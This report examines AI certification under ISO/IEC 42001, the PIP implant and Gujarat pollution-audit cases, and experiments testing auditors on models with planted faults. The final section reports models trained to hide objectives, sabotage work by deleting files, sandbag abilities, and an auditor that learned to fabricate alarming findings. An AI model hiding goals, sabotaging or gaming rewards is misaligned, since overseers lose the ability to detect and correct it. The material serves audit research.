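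**Recertification.** In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again.

The certifier agrees audit dates with the company in advance, but can visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or respond to a change. The company must report major changes to its management system without delay. Replacing one scoring model with another would not normally count as a major change, so the certifier might not examine the hiring tool's March fault until the next surveillance audit.

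### What stage 2 can find that stage 1 cannot

At stage 1 the auditor can confirm that the hiring company's manual requires a fairness test before every release. The auditor could discover only at stage 2 that the March test is missing, or that the committee meant to approve releases has never met.

The auditor's chance of finding the missing test depends on the sample. Suppose the company released 12 changes to its model last year and skipped the test only for the March release. An auditor who picks four of the 12 releases at random has a one-in-three chance of picking that one. Comparing the full list of releases with the full list of tests would be certain to reveal the gap, and might take only a few minutes if the company keeps good records. LRQA warns its clients that a clean result in one area doesn't mean the area has no problems.

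Like any process audit, stage 2 could still miss the penalty for employment gaps if the company had never thought to test for it. The auditor might notice the omission in the risk assessment, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to make sure the client has identified the necessary controls, but the procedure doesn't require the auditor to test the tool.

Customers learn little about any of this, because the audit report goes to the company and the certifier keeps it confidential. Anyone who asks can normally find out whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, but they can't find out how many nonconformities the auditors recorded or what the company withheld.

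### Who checks the certifiers

Private certifiers, not ISO, audit companies and issue certificates. An accreditation body can assess whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Most accreditation bodies are national, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. A certifier can work without accreditation, so a customer should check whether the certificate is accredited.

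Accreditation is itself a conformity assessment, and part of it is a document review. The certifier writes on the Indian board's checklist where its procedures meet each rule, and the board's assessors mark whether they agree. The rules also require companies to let accreditation staff observe audits where applicable, so the accreditation body can see how auditors behave in practice.

ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from doing their clients' internal audits. This stops a certifier from auditing its own work, but the company under audit still chooses and pays the certifier.

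An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and some recent experience of auditing management systems. A team leader must normally have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done that when the rules were published in 2025, so three information security audits count instead until as late as the end of 2027. During that time, the person leading an AI audit may never have taken part in one. The audit team as a whole must understand the client's technology, but one year of AI-related work is a low minimum for someone who has to judge whether a company has overlooked a risk.

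The rules also fix how much time an audit takes. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an American accounting firm, gives these starting figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | Company that handles the full AI life cycle | AI developer, provider or user | Company with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
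| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

A day here means one auditor's working day, so two auditors would finish five days of work in two and a half. If stage 1 takes two days, as at LRQA, a ten-person company that handles the full life cycle would get about three days of stage 2. For a company of 175 people, 13 eight-hour days give the auditors about 36 minutes per person for all their work, including the report.

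Certifiers must also consider the client's complexity and risks, and they cannot reduce the calculated total. Still, headcount is a questionable starting point for AI audits. In a factory, more workers usually means more processes to inspect, but a team of ten can build a model that millions of people use. That team would start with fewer audit days than a 40-person team whose model sorts its own company's invoices.

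### How many certificates there are

There is no reliable worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. ISMS.online put the figure at fewer than 500 in early 2026, and NovelVista put it at about 350 by the middle of the year. Both companies sell services connected with the standard, and NovelVista notes that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. The true figure is probably in the hundreds, but it could be higher if both sources missed many certificates.

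Older standards have far more certificates than ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, 676,232 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The survey covers 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them.

Counts of accredited certifiers are also incomplete. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four by September 2026. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024. An undated ANSI article, *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, reports that 15 certifiers had applied and a few were close to finishing. Adding up such figures would count some certifiers more than once. The British certifier BSI, for example, is accredited by the American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

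### What AWS's certificate covers

In November 2024, AWS became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate. According to AWS, it covers Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office staff; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

The announced scope of AWS's certificate covers only four of its AI services. It excludes Rekognition, for example, which analyses faces and other images. The certificate also doesn't mean that anyone has tested the four services and found them accurate. If Transcribe made twice as many mistakes with Scottish accents as with American ones, AWS could still keep its certificate, provided it had assessed that risk and dealt with it according to its own procedures.

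The certificate is easiest to misunderstand for Bedrock. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool builds its next version on a model it reaches through Bedrock. The certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but not the hiring company's instructions to the model, its choice of cut-off score or its fairness tests, where a penalty for employment gaps could easily arise. AWS encourages a broader reading when it writes that customers gain assurance about their own ability to build and run AI applications responsibly, which an audit of AWS can't establish.

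AWS also reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. This is a modestly good sign about its procedures, but it means only that the auditors recorded no problems in what they examined. The four services could still have faults. The original audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so that standard's rules on auditor competence and audit time did not yet apply.

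Some companies certify much narrower scopes. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Suprema, a South Korean maker of access control equipment, has a certificate for the AI in two series of door terminals and one software platform. This scope is easier to understand, because a buyer can check whether it covers a particular terminal. But a hospital that wants to know how often the terminal opens the door to the wrong person will need test results, which the certificate doesn't include.

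### Do certified companies perform better?

There is very little evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer or fairer. *CORTEX* cites two early studies, one in logistics (Mazzinghy and colleagues, 2025) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar and colleagues, 2024), that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Reputation and trust could rise even if a company's AI had as many faults as before. The 2024 study appeared within about a year of the standard's publication, too early to follow any company through a full three-year cycle.

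The older standards have a longer record. The ISO 14001 studies mentioned earlier linked certification to good practices, and good practices to better performance. Cihon and colleagues report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001.

This makes a benefit plausible, but certification can correlate positively with good practices, and good practices with performance, without certification correlating positively with performance. If the first two correlations are *r* and *s*, the third is certain to be positive only if *r*² + *s*² is greater than 1. With both at 0.5, it could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It might be negative if, for instance, the certified firms were the ones that wrote good procedures because they had the dirtiest factories. Researchers therefore need to measure the link between certification and performance directly.

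Even if certified companies had fewer faults, the cause could be selection, because well-run firms find it easier to get certified. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI companies, half are careful and have two serious faults each a year, and half are careless and have six. Certification doesn't affect these rates. If 40 of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones get certified, the certified group will average 2.8 faults and the uncertified group 5.2, so certification will appear to cut faults by almost half.

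In this example, a customer who picks a certified supplier can expect fewer faults and may not care why. A government considering compulsory certification should care a great deal about the reason, because forcing the other 50 companies to get certified would leave the overall average at four. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare how firms change after certification with how similar uncertified firms change over the same period. That still wouldn't rule out a third cause, such as a new chief executive who both seeks the certificate and improves the company's practices.

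Some certified firms also follow a standard mainly on paper. Cihon and colleagues describe research in which firms adopted some parts of a certification programme in substance and others only symbolically, sometimes because people inside the firm disagreed about whether it mattered. An AI company might run its fairness tests properly because its engineers value them, but fill in its impact assessments only in the week before the audit. Some studies found that firms with higher revenues adopted standards more substantively because they could afford to. This further complicates the comparison, since richer firms may also perform better for other reasons.

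Cihon and colleagues argue that companies are less inclined to comply only on paper when failing an assessment has serious consequences. Failing a first ISO/IEC 42001 audit has mild ones, because the company can correct the problems and try again, and the certifier has no duty to tell the public. Losing an existing certificate would hurt the company more, especially if big customers insist on one.

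The older results carry over to AI only in part. One argument for a management standard is that procedures last longer than models. A rule that every release needs a fairness test, for example, is as useful for next year's model as for this year's. Cihon and colleagues recommended in 2021 that AI certification emphasise governance criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, and noted that nobody was then certifying the management of AI processes.

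But a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than an AI system's faults. An environmental manager can check whether procedures are working by comparing chimney readings with a legal limit. The hiring company has to decide which kinds of unfairness to measure, and if it leaves out employment gaps, it will keep recording success under its management system. The few hundred companies certified so far are volunteers and early adopters, so selection may distort the first comparisons of AI companies even more than it did the studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001.

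## Breast implants and factory pollution: audits later checked against the truth

Hardly anyone has checked an AI audit against the truth, but there are two well-documented cases in other fields. In France, health inspectors discovered that a breast implant maker had been using an unapproved silicone gel while its auditor kept renewing its certificate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers sent engineers to measure factories' pollution soon after private auditors did, and compared the results.

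### What PIP's auditor checked

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in La Seyne-sur-Mer, France. EU law required it to get a certificate from a notified body but let it choose which one, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

TÜV audited PIP's quality system at the factory. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to review the implants' design file. According to that file, the implants contained a medical gel from the supplier NuSil, but PIP filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

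*Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), by Afssaps, the French agency then responsible for medical device safety, lists 13 TÜV audits between October 1996 and January 2010. The first was a preliminary audit with no recorded verdict, and the other 12 ended favourably. Each audit took one to four days, and the last finished seven weeks before an inspector found the fraud.

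A German court later established that TÜV had announced every visit it made between 1998 and 2008. In those years TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone examine the implants, so it had no independent evidence of what was inside them.

PIP hid the fraud partly through its records. When Afssaps asked about its suppliers in January 2010, the company named only NuSil's gel. An employee later told the agency that PIP had no written procedure for making the other gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that the company had usually hidden the ingredients since 1997. He also said that some models did contain NuSil gel, so an inspector could have opened an implant and found the declared gel.

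Afssaps had missed the fraud too. Its inspectors spent two days at the factory in June 2001 and saw only NuSil's gel. They found one batch in which PIP had mixed the gel's two components at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and promised better quality control, and Afssaps closed the case.

That same month, Afssaps asked PIP to send five implants for laboratory tests. The agency summarised the results in April 2003. They resembled those for other makers' implants, and the agency concluded that the five contained only NuSil gel. But PIP could have chosen which implants to send. If three quarters of the implants in its warehouse had contained the wrong gel, an inspector who picked five at random would have had about a one-in-1,000 chance of getting five with the right gel.

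### How the fraud came out

From 2002 to 2008, Afssaps followed PIP only through reports of incidents with its implants. TÜV didn't send the agency its audit reports, and EU law didn't require it to. The FDA had inspected PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter. PIP didn't mention the letter when it described its American business to Afssaps the following year. In 2006, 28 people in England complained about the implants, but the French authorities didn't know about the complaints at the time.

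The incident reports were a weak signal. Surgeons reported five ruptured PIP implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. By the end of 2009 they had reported ruptures in 0.11% of the PIP implants sold, compared with 0.12% for one competitor. Adding the ruptures PIP reported would have raised PIP's rate to 0.61%, but Afssaps disregarded that figure because it thought PIP reported more of its ruptures than other makers did.

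Surgeons had also left many ruptures unreported. They had reported 78 by the end of 2009, but after the scandal broke, Afssaps learned of another 85 that had happened by that date.

The fraud came to light largely because individuals persisted. A surgeon in Marseille wrote to Afssaps in November 2008 and again in October 2009, and received an answer in March 2010. In November 2009 an expert forwarded a tip-off with photos of raw-material containers that had not come from NuSil, one of them labelled with PIP's name and town. Afssaps questioned the company, found that some of its answers didn't match, and on 16 March 2010 sent an inspector and a device expert to the factory, where they discovered the fraud on the second day.

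PIP had known about this inspection for five days, so surprise was not essential, probably because the inspector had seen a photo of the containers and was checking the factory's materials against the design file.

In its *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012), Afssaps doubted that even an unannounced inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud earlier. Afssaps had an interest in saying so, since it hadn't inspected PIP for almost nine years. But the doubt is reasonable if an unannounced inspection would only have repeated TÜV's routine.

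Afssaps suggested a better routine: inspectors would arrive unannounced and compare the raw materials a company bought with the products it made. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only eight tonnes of the approved kind, the other 22 must have come from somewhere else. A company can hide a few containers on the day of an audit much more easily than it can forge years of a supplier's invoices.

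### When a notified body has to look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that regular, announced visits were enough as long as nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body such as TÜV.

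The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate could remain in force.

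The second rule helps only if the evidence reaches the notified body. An auditor who never reads the invoices is unlikely to find evidence that they need checking. In PIP's case, the photos went to Afssaps, and TÜV completed another favourable audit two months later.

The court also ruled that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. National courts had already disagreed about this. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court to rule on the question by then had found it not liable. After appeals, a French court again found TÜV negligent and partly liable in 2021.

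Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes uncertainty about whether notified bodies still had to make surprise visits. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in April 2017, settled the question for higher-risk devices. Unlike the AI Act, it requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, during which the notified body must test a sample of the products.

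A company that began to cheat just after a surprise audit could sell faulty products for up to five years before the next one, unless an announced audit or a tip-off exposed it first.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

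Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly placed 233 in the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the usual one. The new system made four changes:

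- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories in the usual system reported paying 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
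- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories in the usual system. They didn't warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator.

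Auditors in the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Together with the low fees, this suggests that some auditors made up their numbers without measuring anything.

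Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, and could have run more cleanly on the day of the audit. But this doesn't explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. Factories in the new system also knew the audit date, yet their auditors' readings were much closer to the colleges' repeat readings.

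The published results for all pollutants make it possible to estimate the highest detection rate the auditors could have had:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The last row assumes that every reading the auditors reported as over the limit was correct, so the true detection rates were probably lower. Duflo and colleagues, using their own measure, found that the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

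In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and those firms reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

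The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It seldom closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases. Factories far over the limit therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

The size of the fall is uncertain because a few factories in the usual system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real because those factories had a record of violations. They tentatively put the new system's costs at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but these estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

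### Does it matter who pays?

The experiment is often relevant to arguments about who should pay auditors, but it can't settle them, because the researchers tested all four changes together. They had too few factories to test each one separately.

There is some evidence about two of the changes. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a decline. In the usual system, auditors became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their client factories, apparently because they realised that someone might check their other readings there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible.

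Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a few of their measurements. If a central fund pays well but nobody checks the work, an auditor can take both the fee and a bribe. An auditor assigned at random will still skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. A government that changed only who pays could easily get a smaller effect than Gujarat did, or none.

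Gujarat's changes would not necessarily have exposed PIP either. PIP chose and paid TÜV, which created a conflict of interest, but TÜV never tested the gel, so it could have given the same favourable verdicts in good faith. A randomly assigned auditor following the same routine would probably have passed PIP too, and a second auditor repeating it would have agreed with the first. Exposing PIP required an auditor who examined the product itself. Gujarat's auditors already had to make direct checks of this kind, but they needed a reason to report what they found.

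### What carries over to AI

Repeat checks would work best for AI where the first auditor's result is a number a second auditor can reproduce. For a hiring tool, the second auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from the same applicants' records. In one respect this is easier than rechecking factory pollution in Gujarat, because pollution changes from day to day, while a saved copy of a model stays the same. The company would have to keep the version the first auditor tested.

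A second reading of a factory's smoke comes much closer to the truth than a second opinion about a chatbot's safety, because many questions about AI have no agreed measurement. Two competent, honest auditors could use different tests to judge whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and reach different answers. Paying them to agree might lead both to choose the most predictable test, even if it missed the worst failures.

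Matching purchases against output would only partly work for AI companies. PIP had to buy tonnes of silicone, so other companies had invoices for it. An AI company can replace a model without buying anything, and it controls most of the records of the change. An auditor could still compare bills for computing power with the safety tests a company says it ran, although the bills wouldn't show whether the tests were any good.

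A fault that an AI audit missed would also be harder to discover by accident. A surgeon who removes a ruptured implant can see that it has failed and find out who made it, yet surgeons reported fewer than half of the PIP ruptures now known to have happened by 2009. When a hiring tool marks down an applicant for a gap in employment, the applicant usually sees only a rejection.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants by standard methods. An auditor of an advanced AI company may need months to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, which would save effort but give the auditor and client more time to grow close. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could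 revoke accreditation. Such a body could also commission repeat checks.

Gujarat's factories had a reason to care about honest reports because the regulator could cut off their electricity. In New York, a more honest audit of a hiring tool could lead to a lawsuit, but not to a fine for a low impact ratio.

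## Experiments that test auditors on AI models with planted faults

Researchers can test how good AI auditors are without waiting for a scandal like PIP's. They can train a fault into a model, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and grade the auditors' reports. Because the researchers know which models are faulty, they can measure the detection rate directly, and if they include sound models, they can also count false fails. These experiments test system audits, sometimes with access to training data. The auditors don't interview engineers or read release records, so the results are little evidence of how well process audits work.

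### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated the same faulty model, a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human raters by scoring answers. The imitation is imperfect, so a chatbot can earn high scores with answers that people wouldn't want. The organisers invented 52 errors of this kind. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The organisers trained Claude on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the high scores described in the documents, so the organisers concluded that Claude had learned a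 general objective of pleasing reward models. Claude readily revealed this objective when asked, so they also trained it not to reveal it.

Three teams received the model and a sample of its training data. The fourth had no training data, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that this team could only query the model through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers. After an open investigation, the organisers gave every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to identify errors in reward models as the cause and list the 52 behaviours. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

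The decisive evidence was a very small set of training documents about the reward models' errors. A team that found these documents could read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it had learned about them. A single researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which features became active, and found one that responded to text about reward models' errors.

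Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked equally well. But the sparse autoencoder did better when the search started from a strange recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors.

Four teams are a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team without training data had a one-in-four chance of being the one. That team also lacked access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. Teams also differ in skill. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

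The teams can't play the same game again, because they now know the answer. To get a larger sample, Anthropic built an AI investigator with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator solved the game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis within a single run, and combining the findings of many runs raised the figure to 42%. Both rates may overstate how well it would do in other audits, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it. It failed in most runs even though it had the kinds of access that had helped the successful teams.

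### AuditBench

A game with one faulty model can't show how auditors would cope with other faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included agreeing with users even when they were wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

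Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then had standard training not to reveal the behaviour, and the other had a stronger form of that training. The researchers report that this step was necessary because, before it, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%.

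The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
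|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. User sampling exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated such users with how it treated everyone else. The helper was a second AI that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

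The way the researchers trained the fault into the model mattered as much as the tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and received the standard training against disclosure, but in only 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the first group, while on the second no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tested an audit method only on the first group would greatly overestimate how well it works.

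Success also varied with the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output separately for useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, for three reasons.

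Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.

Steering a model towards honesty, by altering its internal activity while it answers, could also distract the agent. It often produced admissions of faults that the model didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on these false leads.

Sometimes the agent saw the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It might have found the fault if it had given the model an impossible programming task and read the result.

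Auditors may also miss some faults because the models show them only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of AuditBench, based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour, meaning they showed it on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and much more often than the original Qwen model did. All the Llama models showed their planted behaviours more than the original Llama did, but an auditor can still easily miss a weak fault.

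### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. Real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a real audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated agent put the five models through thousands of test conversations, using a lighter version of Anthropic's usual pre-release checks. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the results.

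Bowman classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% and each of the other two less than 50%. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but this finding got lost in the overall summary because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

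This is encouraging evidence for combining automated tests with a human reader, but the faults were relatively easy to find. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged work openly. A model that made its code slightly worse in ways that looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* describes a different game, on models that hide their abilities, in which the auditors wrongly suspected sound models and cleared a faulty one.

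AI auditors can also report many faults that don't exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on answers from the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. With two other sets of instructions, it did so about half the time. The usual false alarm was a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could describe almost any chatbot.

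In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how often an AI auditor missed flaws and raised false alarms on models that predict stroke outcomes. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group of patients, and added eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models.

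Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems the auditor reported across all runs, and 60% of these failed their test. Most of the failures were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 didn't exist. An auditor like this would be useful if someone checked every report before acting on it. Its high detection rate is less impressive because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds to look for. A simple program written to find those kinds found all 24 flaws.

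The way developers train an AI auditor can cause false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying planted behaviours. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, but they had to include models without planted faults in the training to keep false alarms low. In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid underreported pollution, whereas rewarding an auditor for alarming findings leads it to exaggerate problems. Rewarding accuracy helped in both cases.

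### Is black-box access enough?

In January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that month, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that such access was too little. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. An auditor limited to queries also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

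With white-box access, auditors can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. They can look for concepts inside the model, or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. This information helps auditors decide where to look.

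*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum auditors need. Queries give direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, work on any type of model, and are easy to repeat. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit.

The 2025 game mainly supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access, because the training data was decisive. It is weaker evidence for white-box access, because a plain search found the same documents as the sparse autoencoder.

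In AuditBench, deeper access did not reliably improve detection. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The best tools worked without access to the model's internals.

But those tools needed more than ordinary API access, which was roughly what the agent had when it scored 35.5%, so an outside auditor might have to ask the developer for them. The white-box tools were also a small selection, used by a small AI model. Several gave it only ready-made readings from 50 fixed prompts, and it couldn't further train the model it was auditing. AuditBench therefore doesn't show what a skilled human could achieve with full white-box access.

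Goyal and colleagues compared levels of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. An auditor who suspects bias in a hiring tool would probably do better to negotiate for more test applications than for the model's weights.

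In the second task, the auditor had to detect when a developer secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The score was the chance that the auditor would rate a randomly chosen dishonest case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With black-box access, which showed only the model's final prediction, the auditor scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Deeper access raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

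The third task was to detect lies in four large language models. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the auditors' score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data and full access, the auditors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, access to the internal layers made them worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original lies.

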